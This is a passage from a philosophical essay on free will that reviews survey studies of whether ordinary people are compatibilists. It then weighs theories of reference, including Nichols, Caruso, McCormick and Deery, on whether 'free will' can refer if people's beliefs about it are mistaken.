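
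In a final experiment, Nichols and Knobe told 19 students about the conflicting results and had them choose between the two judgments. Ten decided that nobody in Universe A can be responsible, and nine decided that Bill is. The sample is tiny, but it doesn't suggest that people who notice the conflict all resolve it the same way.

### Other countries and other languages

In *Is Belief in Free Will a Cultural Universal?* (2010), Sarkissian, Chatterjee and colleagues described the two universes to 231 students in four countries or territories and asked them the abstract question.

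| Sample | Students | Said our universe is not deterministic | Said nobody in Universe A can be fully responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 66 | 82% | 75% |
| India | 55 | 85% | 72% |
| Hong Kong | 40 | 65% | 63% |
| Colombia | 70 | 77% | 68% |

The differences between the samples were not statistically significant. Coyne's *Does the average person believe in determinism, free will, and moral responsibility?* (Why Evolution Is True, 2014) cites this study as evidence that most people are incompatibilists. Sarkissian and colleagues add that other experimenters have found similar answers when they asked about free will or blame instead of full responsibility, and when they left out the statement that decisions in Universe A "had to happen", a phrase that may suggest fate. The abstract result therefore doesn't depend on one wording.

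Of the minority of students who thought our own universe is deterministic, 61 percent gave the opposite answer, that people in Universe A can be fully responsible. Sarkissian and colleagues infer that if people came to accept determinism, they would still believe in moral responsibility. That would help the revisionists' case, but these students may have accepted determinism more readily because they already saw it as no threat to responsibility. People who start out thinking that determinism rules out responsibility might stop believing in responsibility if they learned that determinism is true.

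A later survey covered 5,268 people in twenty countries and sixteen languages. About half of them read a version of the story in which Bill commits murder in a deterministic universe, and nearly a third of these failed a question checking whether they understood that earlier events caused the killing. Of the 1,645 who passed, 47 percent said that Bill acted freely. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated his control at 3.3 on average, but his blameworthiness at 4.7 and the punishment he deserved at 5.0. So they tended to blame Bill even though they doubted that he was free or in control.

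Figdor and Phelan also found that judgments of free will and of moral responsibility can vary independently. Researchers who ask only about blame may therefore overestimate how many people think free will is compatible with determinism. The finding is also a problem for philosophers who define free will as whatever control responsibility requires, since ordinary speakers don't seem to always apply the two terms together.

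The other participants in the international survey read about Martin, who is deciding whether to kill a friend. Scientists have put a chip in his brain and will use it to make him kill if he decides not to, but he decides to kill and they never intervene. Although Martin had no alternative, 82 percent said he acted freely. People in the Americas, Europe and the Middle East therefore seem to care less about whether someone could have done otherwise than about whether the act began with him. This fits Harris's description of free will, as being the source of what one does, better than Coyne's. But in most of the Asian samples, participants judged Bill and Martin much alike.

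The survey also included a short test of problems with tempting wrong answers. People who did well on it were less likely to say that Bill acted freely, both in Asia and elsewhere. An incompatibilist could take this as a sign that people reach her view when they think harder, although the correlation was weak.

Translation may be a further problem. *The weirdness of belief in free will* compares the English term with its dictionary equivalents in Chinese, Hindi, Mongolian and Lithuanian, and concludes that only the Lithuanian one expresses the same concept. Sarkissian and colleagues avoided some of this difficulty by asking about moral responsibility, and their students in India and Hong Kong answered in English. This also makes their results weaker evidence of what people in those places would say about free will in their first language.

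### Two ways to misunderstand determinism

Each side has a theory about why people give the other side's answer. *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions* (Murray and Nahmias, 2012) argues that many people who deny free will in a deterministic universe have confused determinism with "bypassing". In bypassing, other causes produce a person's actions without going through her beliefs, desires and reasoning, so these make no difference to what she does.

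Determinism doesn't imply that people's choices make no difference. In 3:16am's *questioning willusionism*, Nahmias distinguishes determinism from the kind of fate suffered by Oedipus, who will sleep with his mother whatever he tries to do. If determinism is true, what happens later depends on what people do now. Fred keeps the money in the wallet because he is selfish, and with Barney's values he would have returned it.

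Many people nevertheless assume that determinism works like fate. The Experimental Philosophy Blog reports that study participants say people's actions in a deterministic universe don't depend on their beliefs and values, and that many later studies have found the same. People who think this have good reason to deny that anyone in such a universe is free. A compatibilist would also deny it if she thought that nobody's reasoning affected what they did.

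The way scientists talk about the brain could encourage the same confusion. Nahmias, in *Folk Fears about Freedom and Responsibility*, argues that reductionism worries people more than determinism does, because they fear that a complete account of the brain would mean their thoughts and reasons have no effect on what they do. This suggests another explanation for why the saxophonist threatened Coyne. Perhaps he thought he was being told that electrical signals, rather than his musical ideas, had produced his solo. If so, his anger isn't evidence that he had a libertarian concept of free will.

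The bypassing theory faces two difficulties. People might first decide that nobody in a deterministic universe makes real choices, and only then conclude that beliefs and values have no effect there. In that case the mistake would result from their incompatibilism rather than cause it. Or, when people say that beliefs and values have no effect, they might mean only that these aren't the ultimate explanation of what people do, since the distant past explains those beliefs and values too. That isn't a misunderstanding, and Harris would agree with it.

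Another possibility is that people picture the self as separate from its beliefs and desires, considering them and then choosing. They could then think that a deterministic universe would contain no such chooser, and so nothing we normally call acting. Their mistake about determinism would come from the ordinary idea of a person. Murray and Nahmias could correct it by explaining determinism better, but they would be correcting part of what people think free will involves, which is close to what revisionists propose.

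The corresponding theory about compatibilist answers is that people give them because they read indeterminism back into the story. In *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics*, Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues distinguish importing from intruding. All readers import details that a story leaves out, such as the colour of the bank. They intrude when they add something that contradicts the story, for instance that Jeremy might not have robbed the bank. Since most people believe that human decisions are undetermined, they may find it hard to set that belief aside even when instructed to.

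To look for intrusion, the researchers gave 1,296 Americans either a version of the supercomputer story or one about a universe that someone re-creates over and over, with the same outcome each time. In some versions a robot took Jeremy's place. About 93 percent passed a simple check by agreeing that the story described a deterministic world. But when the researchers asked more searching questions, such as whether the computer's prediction had even a small chance of being wrong, many of the people who had called Jeremy free and responsible gave answers that implied the story's world was not fully deterministic.

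This largely supports Harris's complaint about the original study, though some of the questions are better tests than others. Anyone who thinks there was a slight chance that the prediction would fail has misunderstood the story. But participants also rated whether Jeremy had the ability to change his mind and whether it was possible for him to do something else. A compatibilist who understood determinism perfectly could say yes to both, in the same sense that Austin could have holed the putt he missed. Counting those answers as mistakes assumes the incompatibilist's reading of "could".

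Both kinds of error can change which side has a majority. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 out of 100 people say that Jeremy acted freely and 40 say that he didn't. If 30 of the 60 think he might not have robbed the bank, they have judged a different story from the one they were given, and leaving them out gives incompatibilists a majority of 40 to 30. If 25 of the 40 think that Jeremy's own beliefs and desires had no effect, they should be left out too, which gives compatibilists a majority of 30 to 15.

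*Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism* observes that supporters of each view have tried to explain away the evidence for the other. A researcher who checks for only one of the errors will remove answers from only one side. Nadelhoffer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine bypassing, because they were testing the evidence for compatibilism. Checking for both errors would be fairer, but it might leave too few people for their answers to show much about everyone else.

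Interviews can help show what people mean by their survey answers. *Is compatibilism intuitive? (2018)* argues against Nahmias that his descriptions of determinism are not equivalent, because in one a computer predicts what Jeremy will do, while in another genes and upbringing cause what Fred values. The paper therefore uses brief interviews to revise the survey question slightly. It argues that the new version gives a better idea of people's intuitions, and that these are not generally compatibilist.

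### Sapolsky's definition

Robert Sapolsky, a neuroscientist at Stanford, denies free will in *Determined: A Science of Life Without Free Will* (2023), but his definition requires more than the ability to have done otherwise. He writes that free will requires neurons to be "completely uninfluenced by all the uncontrollable factors that came before". He challenges believers in free will to consider a man who pulls the trigger of a gun, find the neuron that started the movement without any prior cause, and show that hunger, hormones, genes and childhood had no effect on it.

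In *What Does "Free Will" Mean?*, Vonasch, Danielson and Mele (2025) tested whether ordinary people set such a high standard. They asked 197 Americans about five cases in which something beyond a person's control affects what they do. The percentages below exclude people who neither agreed nor disagreed.

| Case | Agreed there was free will | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a film without full control over one's taste in films | 92.4% | 4.6% |
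| Having a gene that makes people 5 percent more likely to graduate from college | 79.2% | 9.1% |
| Having neurons in the visual cortex that one can't directly control | 73.1% | 16.2% |
| Booking a holiday in Hawaii after seeing an advertisement for it | 87.3% | 7.1% |
| Keeping a dropped $20 bill because of a drug that forces one to follow suggestions | 17.8% | 76.6% |

The first four results are strong evidence that Sapolsky's definition is not the ordinary one. The drug case shows that participants didn't simply attribute free will to everyone. Feltz and Millan had argued in 2015 that many apparent compatibilists do just that, because they call people free even when fate makes an action unavoidable. Andow and Cova (2016) reply in *Why compatibilist intuitions are not mistaken* that a compatibilist can consistently call such a person free if the person is still the source of the action.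 Their two studies suggested that ordinary people think this way.

Sapolsky's standard is also so high that no one would want to meet it. If Tom phones Maya to remind her about the $500 and she pays him because of the call, something outside her control has influenced her neurons, so by Sapolsky's definition she doesn't pay freely. She would be free only if nothing outside her control, including the call, had affected her, and then it would be hard to see how her decision had anything to do with the debt.

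But something can influence a choice without determining it. The advertisement makes people about 3 percent more likely to book a trip to Hawaii, and the gene has a similarly small effect on graduation. Participants could assume that both left the final choice open. Kane would give the same answers, since he thinks a person's character and reasons influence her self-forming choices without determining them. The first four results could have been the same even if all 197 participants had been libertarians.

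The question about the visual cortex has another problem, which is that almost everyone has neurons there. When participants agreed that such people have free will, they may only have meant that people in general do. In John's story, scientists give him a drug that fully determines his decision, but they also override his own inclination, since he is very honest and has considered returning the money. People may deny that he is free for either reason, so the case doesn't show whether they would consider a man free if his own honesty determined his choice.

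An earlier experiment suggests that overriding matters a good deal. Nichols and Knobe report that Woolfolk, Doris and Darley told people about a man whose kidnappers give him a similar drug and order him to do something immoral. Participants held him more responsible if he had wanted to do it all along, even though he couldn't disobey in either version. They still rated his responsibility low overall.

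Vonasch and colleagues claim only that Sapolsky must show that what he denies is free will. That is reasonable, and he could try to do it by relaxing his definition. He might say that no small influence matters on its own, but genes, hormones, upbringing and the rest together leave no room for any other choice. This would be ordinary determinism, and anyone replying to it would have to rely on surveys, such as Nahmias's, that describe complete causation.

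### Does the ordinary concept need revising?

Nahmias concludes, as conventional compatibilists always have, that the ordinary concept needs no revision because people already mean something that determinism doesn't threaten. Vonasch and colleagues make the weaker claim that free will as people understand it is compatible with influences such as genes and advertising. Nahmias's case is stronger than the disputed majorities might suggest, because it doesn't require people to *believe* in determinism. A person can think her choices are undetermined without thinking they have to be undetermined to be free. Similarly, someone may believe that her bank keeps her savings in a vault, but she wouldn't decide she had no savings if she found out that it doesn't.

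This affects how to read several of the results. The 90 percent of students who said that our universe resembles Universe B told Nichols and Knobe what they believed about the world. So did the children and adults in an earlier study by Nichols. He asked them whether events such as a girl stealing a candy bar or a pot of water coming to a boil had to happen if everything had been the same up to that point. Both age groups were more likely to say yes about the water than about the theft.

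Such findings confirm that people ordinarily regard choices as undetermined, but they don't show that choosing *feels* undetermined, which Harris's argument from experience requires. Nahmias and colleagues note that compatibilists and libertarians also disagree about whether it does. They mention a theory of David Velleman's that would explain why people believe their choices are undetermined. Someone who is still deciding doesn't yet know what she will do, and she may conclude from this that there is no fact about what she will do. Her experience would then be accurate, and only her conclusion would be wrong.

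Vonasch and colleagues cite earlier studies by Mele and others in which the great majority of people did not think that free will depends on having an immaterial soul. *Free will beliefs are better predicted by dualism than determinism beliefs* found that, across several cultures, people who believe in free will also tend to believe in a non-physical mind. These findings are compatible, because people can hold two beliefs without thinking that one requires the other. The second finding does suggest that Coyne is right that belief in free will and belief in a non-physical mind tend to go together.

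Even if Nahmias is right about the concept, people may still have to give up much of what they believe about choice. Tom says that Maya could have paid even if everything had been exactly as it was. If determinism is true, he is mistaken, whether or not his idea of freedom depends on that belief. A philosopher who tells him only that his concept needs no revision has left out something he would want to know. The conventional compatibilist and the revisionist would give Tom much the same advice about this belief.

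Nahmias and colleagues also describe a possibility that would make their conclusion harder to defend. Perhaps people want undetermined freedom and consider it the fullest kind, but would settle for less if they learned that determinism was true. They would then call Jeremy free because he has the best kind of freedom available in his world. The researchers say that this would be a moderate revision of a libertarian concept, and that their surveys can't rule it out. It would explain why the same people readily say both that our choices are undetermined and that Jeremy acted freely.

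Nahmias, Morris and colleagues argued in a 2006 companion paper that philosophers should care what people mean by free will. Most philosophers want a theory of free will that bears on ordinary beliefs about moral responsibility, so they can't ignore those beliefs, as they could if "free will" were a purely technical term like "validity" in logic. Surveys are therefore relevant but not decisive, since people might be mistaken about what responsibility requires.

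### Which arguments survive each result

If most people are compatibilists, Harris and Coyne lose their main objection to Dennett. Coyne says the right definition is whatever most people mean, so by his own rule he would have to accept that free will exists. Both men could still say that nobody has a libertarian power of choice, that a great many people believe they have one, and that nobody deserves to suffer for its own sake. Pereboom and Caruso would lose even less, because their case against basic desert doesn't rely on common usage. Vargas would have to withdraw his diagnosis of the ordinary concept, but he could still offer the same account of responsibility as a description of the concept people already have.

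If most people are incompatibilists, Nahmias is wrong that no revision is needed. Dennett would have to give up his account of how people use "could have done otherwise", but he could keep his proposal to correct the concept. Harris and Coyne would be right about the ordinary meaning, but they would still need to explain why the mistaken part of the concept is essential to it, since people have often had false beliefs about things that exist.

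The evidence fits a third possibility better than either of these, which is that most people believe their choices are undetermined, but whether they think freedom depends on this varies with the scenario they are given, the wording of the question and the person. If so, Harris and Coyne have no single ordinary concept to hold fixed, and Nahmias has none to leave as it is. Eliminativists could truthfully say that many people use "free will" for something nobody has, and compatibilists that many use it for something most adults have. But neither side could show whether people have free will just by appealing to what people mean. They would have to argue either that one of these uses settles what the term refers to, or that people have good reason to prefer it.

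## Whether the term can refer if ordinary beliefs about it are wrong

Suppose the evidence had clearly supported Harris and Coyne's view that most people think of free will as the libertarian power to choose otherwise, and suppose nobody has this power. As Vargas objects, it still wouldn't follow that free will doesn't exist. The eliminativist also has to show that a term refers to nothing when its users are this wrong about it.

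### Whales, phlogiston and witches

Caruso (2015) explains in *Free will eliminativism* that Shaun Nichols compares free will with three things that people once had false beliefs about. People used to think whales were fish. When they learned that whales were mammals, they dropped that belief but kept using the word. Chemists once thought that burning wood and rusting metal gave off a substance called phlogiston. When they learned that both processes take up oxygen, they concluded that phlogiston did not exist. And when people stopped believing that some of their neighbours had made pacts with the devil, they decided that there had never been any witches.

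People can decide that a term refers to nothing even if they had applied it to real things, as they did with "witch". So the existence of whales and the nonexistence of phlogiston can't be the whole explanation of why one term survived and the other didn't. The women accused of witchcraft were real, and people could have said that witches exist but have no dealings with the devil. They concluded instead that there were no witches, presumably because the pact was the main reason for calling anyone a witch, and without it the accused had little in common except the accusation. An eliminativist can say the same about free will. People do make choices, but on this view the term was for a power that none of them has.

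The word "whale" kept referring to the same animals after they were reclassified, but this is also weaker evidence than it seems that a word can still refer when speakers are seriously mistaken about the thing it names. Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, point out that before the twentieth century English speakers counted whales as fish, as *Moby-Dick* does. If "fish" then covered any animal that lived and swam like one, those speakers weren't mistaken, and the meaning of "fish" changed later.

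### Two reference-fixing conventions

A reference-fixing convention is a rule that settles what, if anything, a term refers to. On the descriptive convention, which philosophers associate with David Lewis, a term gets its reference from the theory it belongs to. It refers to whatever makes the central claims people make using the term true, and if nothing does, it refers to nothing. "Phlogiston" refers to nothing because it was supposed to name a substance that escapes from both burning wood and rusting iron, and no such substance exists.

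Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam proposed the causal-historical convention in the 1970s. Somebody introduces a word for a particular thing or for samples of a kind, an act philosophers call a baptism. Other people pick up the word and pass it on. Even if their beliefs change, the word still refers to the original thing or, for a kind, to whatever has the same underlying nature as the samples.

*The Reference of Proper Names* (Devitt and Porot, 2018) discusses the case of Jonah, one of Kripke's arguments for this view. Suppose a real prophet inspired the biblical story, but everything in the story is false of him. Nobody else fits the story either, so on the descriptive convention "Jonah" refers to nobody. Kripke thought it more natural to say that Jonah existed and people told a legend about him. Similarly, he argued that if an optical illusion had made three-legged tigers look four-legged,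 we would have been wrong about tigers, but there would still be tigers.

The descriptive convention can be strict or lenient about how many of people's claims must be true for a term to refer. Suppose people make four claims about free will: that normal adults have it and infants don't, that people lose it when drugged or coerced, that people need it to deserve blame, and that it is a power to choose otherwise with the past and the laws of nature held fixed. The self-control Dennett describes fits the claims about infants and coercion, and perhaps the one about blame, but not the one about the past and the laws. So "free will" refers to self-control if fitting most of the claims is enough, but refers to nothing if the claim about the past and the laws is indispensable.

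Eliminativists therefore need a strict version of the descriptive convention, and they need the libertarian claim to be one of the claims that can't be given up. Caruso specifies a "restrictive" descriptivism when he says that this convention leads to eliminativism. But anyone who thinks free will is more like a sunset than like geocentrism will want a more lenient version, and the convention doesn't determine which version is right.

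### Robot cats and free actions

Putnam imagined discovering that the things we call cats have always been robots controlled from Mars. He thought we should then say that cats exist and are robots. If being an animal were part of what fixes the reference of "cat", we would have to say instead that there are no cats. McCormick illustrates Putnam's view with her own cat, Butters. If Butters and the other clear examples of cats all turned out to be robots, she would have to change her idea of cats, but Butters would still be a cat.

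Ordinary speakers don't all agree with Putnam. Braisby, Franks and Hampton (1996), in *Essentialism, word use, and concepts*, tried stories like this one on volunteers. Hansen (2015) reports in *Experimental Philosophy of Language* that 58 percent responded as Putnam would in one experiment and 76 percent in another. In the first experiment, 31 percent contradicted themselves by giving the same verdict, true or false, on the statement that Tibby is a cat although we were wrong about her being a mammal and on the statement that Tibby is not a cat although she is a robot controlled from Mars.

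In *The mad scientist meets the robot cats*, Heller (1996) applied Putnam's idea to free will. Compatibilists had long offered definitions of free action, and their critics had answered with counterexamples, such as Luke, the agoraphobic who would go outside if he chose to. Heller pointed out that such a counterexample shows only that the definition doesn't match our concept. Our concept of a cat doesn't include being a robot, but cats might turn out to be robots. Similarly, free actions might turn out to be what a compatibilist says they are, even if no compatibilist definition matches our concept of them.

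On this approach, we begin with clear examples of free action. A woman signs her mortgage papers after reading them, a man orders coffee because he prefers it to tea, and Maya spends Tom's $500 on a weekend away. We then investigate what these actions have in common. If the common feature is that each person was able to recognise reasons and act on them, then free action is action done with that ability, even if all three believe their choices were undetermined.

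The sentence "free will exists" is therefore false on a strict descriptive convention that includes the libertarian claim if nobody has the libertarian power. On the causal-historical convention, it is true if the clear examples share an underlying nature, whatever people believe about them. But Heller's method doesn't guarantee that compatibilists are right. If Kane is right about the brain, some of the clearest examples of free action may share a kind of indeterminism, and free will would then be libertarian. Or the examples may have nothing important in common, and the term would then fail to refer on the causal-historical convention too.

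### Nichols's discretionary view

Nichols argues in *Bound* (2015) that the term "free will" can follow either convention for reference, and that speakers' practical interests can determine which one applies. He calls this the discretionary view. When Galen Strawson says that free will doesn't exist, he means that nothing fits the ordinary description, and it would be uncharitable to read him as denying a real ability that people have misunderstood. When Vargas says that free will isn't what we thought, he must be using the term for something real, since otherwise his claim would be false. Nichols concludes that both are right.

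This conclusion relies on experiments that Nichols, Ángel Pinillos and Ron Mallon published in *Ambiguous Reference* (2016). They told participants about the catoblepas, a beast that medieval writers described as having scales on its back, a head like a bull's and a gaze that killed. In the story, researchers think these descriptions came from encounters with wildebeest. Catoblepas do not exist on the descriptive convention, because nothing fits the description, but they do on the causal-historical convention, because the word refers to wildebeest.

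According to Hansen, most participants said that catoblepas were more like goblins, which don't exist, than like rabbits, which do. They were less inclined to say so if they had just read about early scientists who had many false beliefs about triceratops, such as that it was a bison. In another experiment, participants agreed more strongly that "catoblepas" refers to wildebeest than that catoblepas exist. In the last experiment, which emphasized the history of the word more, the same people tended to agree that catoblepas are wildebeest and to deny that catoblepas exist. Since wildebeest do exist, Nichols and his colleagues infer that people switch conventions from one sentence to the next.

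Hansen mentions a simpler explanation of one of these results. When people agree that "catoblepas" refers to wildebeest, they may mean only that the legend started with wildebeest. That could be true even if no catoblepas exists.

Devitt and Porter expected a better test to show that Kripke and Putnam were right. They removed the deadly gaze from the story, explained how each mistake about wildebeest arose, and asked 80 people what a textbook on the history of science should say about catoblepas. Of the 53 whose answers were clear, 30 wrote as if the animals were real and 23 as if they weren't. The researchers then showed new participants one statement each. Among those who read that catoblepas were real animals that people had described falsely, 89 percent called the statement true, and among those who read that catoblepas did not really exist, 82.5 percent called that true. When the researchers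 showed 62 people both statements, one after the other, half of them contradicted themselves.

These people could have been switching between two meanings, as Nichols's theory predicts, but nothing in their explanations suggested they were aware of doing so. Devitt and Porter blame the test, because the participants had never seen the word "catoblepas" and so it had no established meaning in their language for an experiment to reveal. This objection applies equally to the experiments by Nichols and his colleagues.

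Tests with more ordinary examples have given the ambiguity theory little support. In a Finnish experiment that Hansen describes, people judged whether it had been correct to call two substances the same if the substances later turned out to differ in deep structure. Only 17 percent chose "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no". *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023) tested 600 people with examples such as a liquid that looks just like water but isn't H2O, and did not confirm the theory's predictions.

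In an experiment by James Genone and Tania Lombrozo, participants judged whether two speakers who used the invented disease name "tyleritis" had the same disease in mind. When the speakers associated the same description with the word and had got the word from the same source, 98 percent said yes. When both differed, 2 percent did. When only the source was the same, 44 percent said yes, and when only the description was the same, 53 percent did. Participants who relied on the source in one of these last two cases didn't consistently rely on it in the other. Genone and Lombrozo conclude that most people take both the description and the source into account, as two parts of a single meaning.

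Devitt and Porter think this "hybrid" theory is right for many everyday words, such as "water" and "salmon". The two ingredients normally agree, and where they conflict there is no fact about whether the word applies. If "free will" works like this, nothing about the term's present meaning makes "free will exists" true or false. Neither Strawson nor Vargas would then be right, although Nichols says both are. Speakers would have to decide how to use the term from now on, so Nichols's appeal to practical interests would still be relevant.

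But "free will" may be a better candidate for ambiguity than "water". Devitt and Porter's main objection to the ambiguity theory is that a word with two meanings should have two regular uses, and they see no sign of this with "water". Dennett's notary and the student who worries about physics do seem to use "free will" in two regular ways. This doesn't require two conventions, however, because each could be using a different description. Devitt and Porter suggest that words which serve practical purposes often get their reference from practically important features. For the notary, these would be competence and the absence of threats, and plenty of people meet that description. So Nichols may be right that the denier and the reviser can both speak truly, although his experiments don't establish it.

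A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises two further problems. First, Nichols defends moral anger and retribution at length, so speaking as an eliminativist doesn't change how he thinks people should treat each other. Second, he argues only that people have no good reason to think their choices are undetermined, because they can't observe what causes their decisions and wrongly infer that nothing determines them. This could explain why people believe in libertarian free will, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. Nichols's case that "free will doesn't exist" can be true therefore depends on his assumption that nobody has the libertarian power.

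In an earlier, more sceptical paper, *Against Arguments from Reference* (2009), Nichols and Mallon, writing with colleagues including Machery, criticised philosophers for drawing conclusions about what exists from theories of reference. They relied on a study about a man called Gödel who becomes famous for a theorem he stole. Participants were asked whether a speaker who has heard only that Gödel proved the theorem is, when using his name, talking about the thief or the real discoverer. The thief was chosen by 58 percent of the Western participants but only 29 percent of the East Asian ones. If theories of reference depend on judgments like these, and the judgments vary this much, neither eliminativists nor preservationists can safely rest their case on one theory.

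### Caruso's argument from experience

Caruso accepts Nichols's two conventions but argues that free will doesn't exist on either of them. The causal-historical convention requires a baptism, an initial act of naming, and nobody could have pointed at free will as sailors pointed at whales. Caruso thinks the first users of the term were referring to the experience of acting freely. He and Nichols have both argued that we experience our choices as undetermined. If no choices are undetermined, this experience is an illusion, and Caruso concludes that the term refers to nothing.

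To show that the experience came first, Caruso asks us to imagine people who respond to reasons as well as we do but never feel that they are acting freely. They might be like patients with anarchic hand syndrome, who feel that one of their hands acts by itself. Caruso doubts that such people would ever have introduced the term "free will", or needed it to distinguish voluntary from involuntary movements. People using a Ouija board move the pointer purposefully but may sincerely deny that they are moving it.

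Caruso also considers other things the first users of the term could have named. He thinks the ability to respond to reasons is too narrow to capture how people saw themselves in pre-scientific times, when they probably believed in souls. He also thinks practices of blame vary too much between cultures to be what the term named. Tamler Sommers, a philosopher who studies this variation, describes societies with a strong code of honour in which people may avenge a murder by killing one of the murderer's relatives, who had no control over the crime.

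These arguments make it plausible that people would not have talked about free will without a feeling of freedom. But a word need not refer to the feeling that led people to introduce it. People who never felt warmth might not have introduced the word "heat", but heat isn't a feeling. Heat also exists, although many people once believed it was a fluid. The first users of a word don't have to understand what they are naming, either. People named water long before anyone knew its chemistry.

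Caruso's conclusion depends on what the first users of the term meant to name. If they meant whatever is going on when someone has this feeling, the term refers to something real, since the person is usually weighing her options and acting on one of them. If they meant the feeling itself, that exists too. Caruso notes that Kripke thought "pain" gets its reference from how pain feels, but nobody infers that there is no pain. The term fails to refer only if they meant a power that is exactly as the feeling presents it. This picks out the power by a strict description, so Caruso seems to have returned to the descriptive convention.

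### McCormick's dilemma

McCormick presents a similar objection as a dilemma. Caruso must either include a libertarian description in the baptism, which the causal-historical convention doesn't allow, or claim that a word that fails to refer at first can never refer later.

McCormick overstates the first part, because a baptism needs some description. Butters is a cat, a mammal and a pet, and someone who only pointed at him and said a word would not have settled which of these the word named. Her own example also shows this. She imagines Johann Becher, the chemist behind the phlogiston theory, pointing at some rust and some smoke and calling both "phlogiston". She says he would have failed to name anything because nothing unifies the two. But burning and rusting are both forms of oxidation, so pointing alone could have made "phlogiston" a name for oxidation. It would have failed only if Becher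 meant a substance that the wood and the metal gave off.

Caruso may therefore include some description, but he has to show that the description was libertarian. McCormick's better point is that even if the experience of choosing is partly libertarian, it also includes a sense of considering reasons and of doing what one decided to do. The term's first users could have had these features in mind.

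The other half of the dilemma holds up well. Even if the first users of the term tried to name a libertarian power and failed, later speakers could still have attached it to something real, and McCormick sees no reason why the first failure should rule this out. Words do change their reference. In a well-known example from the philosopher Gareth Evans, "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland and came to refer to the island because of a misunderstanding. Koch and Wiegmann (2022), in *Folk Intuitions about Reference Change and the Causal Theory of Reference*, found that ordinary people also judge that reference can change in this way.

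This blocks Caruso's inference from a failed baptism to the claim that free will doesn't exist now, but it doesn't show that a second baptism has taken place. The notary's use of "free will" is some evidence that it has, at least in law. McCormick also allows that philosophers could deliberately carry out a second baptism. She admits that this would change the subject, but thinks that is harmless if they say so openly.

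### Deery's natural kind

A baptism, whether early or late, succeeds only if there is something for the term to name. Oisín Deery argues in *Free actions as a natural kind* (2021) that free actions are a natural kind, a category that exists whether or not anyone has defined it correctly. On the theory he adopts, a kind is a cluster of features that tend to occur together because something keeps them together. Orangutans, for example, share many features because of their common descent, and an orangutan that lacks one of them is still an orangutan. In *Free Choices Are a Natural Kind*, Deery applies this theory to people, arguing that they choose freely as long as they exercise enough of a cluster of related capacities.

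This approach reverses the usual order of the debate, in which philosophers ask whether free will is compatible with determinism before they ask whether anyone has it. Deery (2021) first argues that free will exists, then observes that his view favours compatibilism over libertarianism. He also rejects Caruso's premise that the experience of freedom is an illusion, arguing in *Naturally Free Action* that this experience is typically accurate even if determinism is true. If he is right, a baptism based on that experience would have succeeded.

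Deery regards what he calls the Martian-control objection as the main obstacle to his view. Suppose we discovered that Martians had controlled everything anyone ever did. If "free action" worked like "cat", we would have to say that free actions exist and that Martians control them. But most people would surely say that we had never been free. This suggests that "free action" has some descriptive content that "cat" lacks, including at least the condition that nobody else is in control.

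A theory based on capacities can partly meet the objection. If the Martians moved people's bodies without using their ability to reason, the supposed examples of free action would lack the capacities that make up the kind, and Deery could deny that they were free. The objection is harder to meet if the Martians worked through people's reasoning by giving them the desires and beliefs that led to each choice. Philosophers already disagree about whether someone manipulated in that way can act freely, as they do about Pereboom's murderer Plum, and the theory of natural kinds doesn't settle that disagreement.

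Human beings plausibly have a cluster of capacities for self-control that tend to develop together, and hardly any eliminativist denies this. Deery also has to show that "free will" refers to this cluster. The fact that the cluster is a natural kind doesn't show this, just as the fact that Sicily is a real island doesn't show that it is Atlantis. McCormick finds Deery's arguments persuasive but prefers a case for preservationism that needs fewer other commitments.

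### Should concern for victims decide?

McCormick's own argument starts from Nichols's claim that practical interests determine which convention applies. She argues that if two groups have different interests, we can ask whose matter more and adopt that group's convention for everyone.

McCormick begins with Anne, a village healer in a community that burns witches. Anne's friend says there are no witches, meaning people who have made a pact with the devil. A scholar interested in traditional medicine says there are witches and that Anne is one, meaning that she knows how to use herbs. On Nichols's view both speak truly, but the scholar's remark could get Anne killed. Preventing that matters more than learning about herbs, so McCormick thinks everyone there should use "witch" descriptively, as the friend does. The scholar can call Anne a healer instead.

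In McCormick's second example, a dictator named Vlad has invaded a neighbouring country and ordered attacks on civilians. Yulia lost her only child in an airstrike and was assaulted by Vlad's soldiers. At his trial, she says that he acted freely and is to blame. Vlad's lawyers answer that his genes and brutal upbringing were not up to him, so he isn't free in the sense that basic desert requires. McCormick says that both sides speak truly on the discretionary view, but the tribunal can't find Vlad both innocent and guilty. She thinks the tribunal should side with Yulia, because wrongdoing can imply that the victim doesn't matter, and failing to hold the wrongdoer responsible may seem to confirm that. McCormick concludes that protecting victims matters more than sparing wrongdoers harm they may not deserve, so we should adopt the convention on which free will exists.

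McCormick's two examples don't fit together as well as she needs them to. In Anne's case, the danger of harming someone who doesn't deserve it is a reason to use the stricter convention. McCormick acknowledges the same danger in Vlad's case, but thinks concern for victims outweighs it there. She says nobody is a victim if the scholar stops calling Anne a witch. Anne's neighbours would have disagreed, since they blamed witches for sick children and dead cattle. We can dismiss their concern because we know witchcraft didn't cause these things, whereas Vlad did harm Yulia. But that is a fact about what Vlad did, which his lawyers accept.

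The tribunal also doesn't face the contradiction that McCormick describes. If "free" has two senses, Vlad acted freely in one and not in the other, just as a man can be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player. The judges would then have to ask which sense matters for punishment. Adopting Yulia's convention makes her sentence true, but the lawyers could accept the convention and restate their objection without the word "free". They could say that Vlad ordered the attacks deliberately and in full control of himself, but still doesn't deserve to suffer for its own sake. The tribunal's change of vocabulary wouldn't affect whether that objection is sound.

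McCormick also says that preservationists want to pick out the kind of action that makes an implicit claim about how much other people matter. Vlad's orders are actions of that kind, but ordering coffee isn't, even though people ordinarily count it as free too. Her account of what "free will" refers to fits wrongdoing much better than free action in general.

Her argument does give tribunals a practical reason, independent of any theory of reference, to keep calling Vlad's actions free. If the judges announced that he had not acted freely, Yulia might well take them to mean that he couldn't help it or that what happened to her was nobody's fault, and the lawyers have shown neither. An eliminativist who wanted to avoid this misunderstanding would have to explain at length that he was denying only a libertarian power.

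## Whether a new definition changes the subject

McCormick thinks philosophers may deliberately attach the term "free will" to something new, even if this changes the subject, as long as they say so. Dennett denies that he is changing the subject and describes compatibilism as a "sympathetic reconstruction" of the ordinary concept. Harris replies that Dennett is thinking about something else, rather than thinking more clearly about the same phenomenon.

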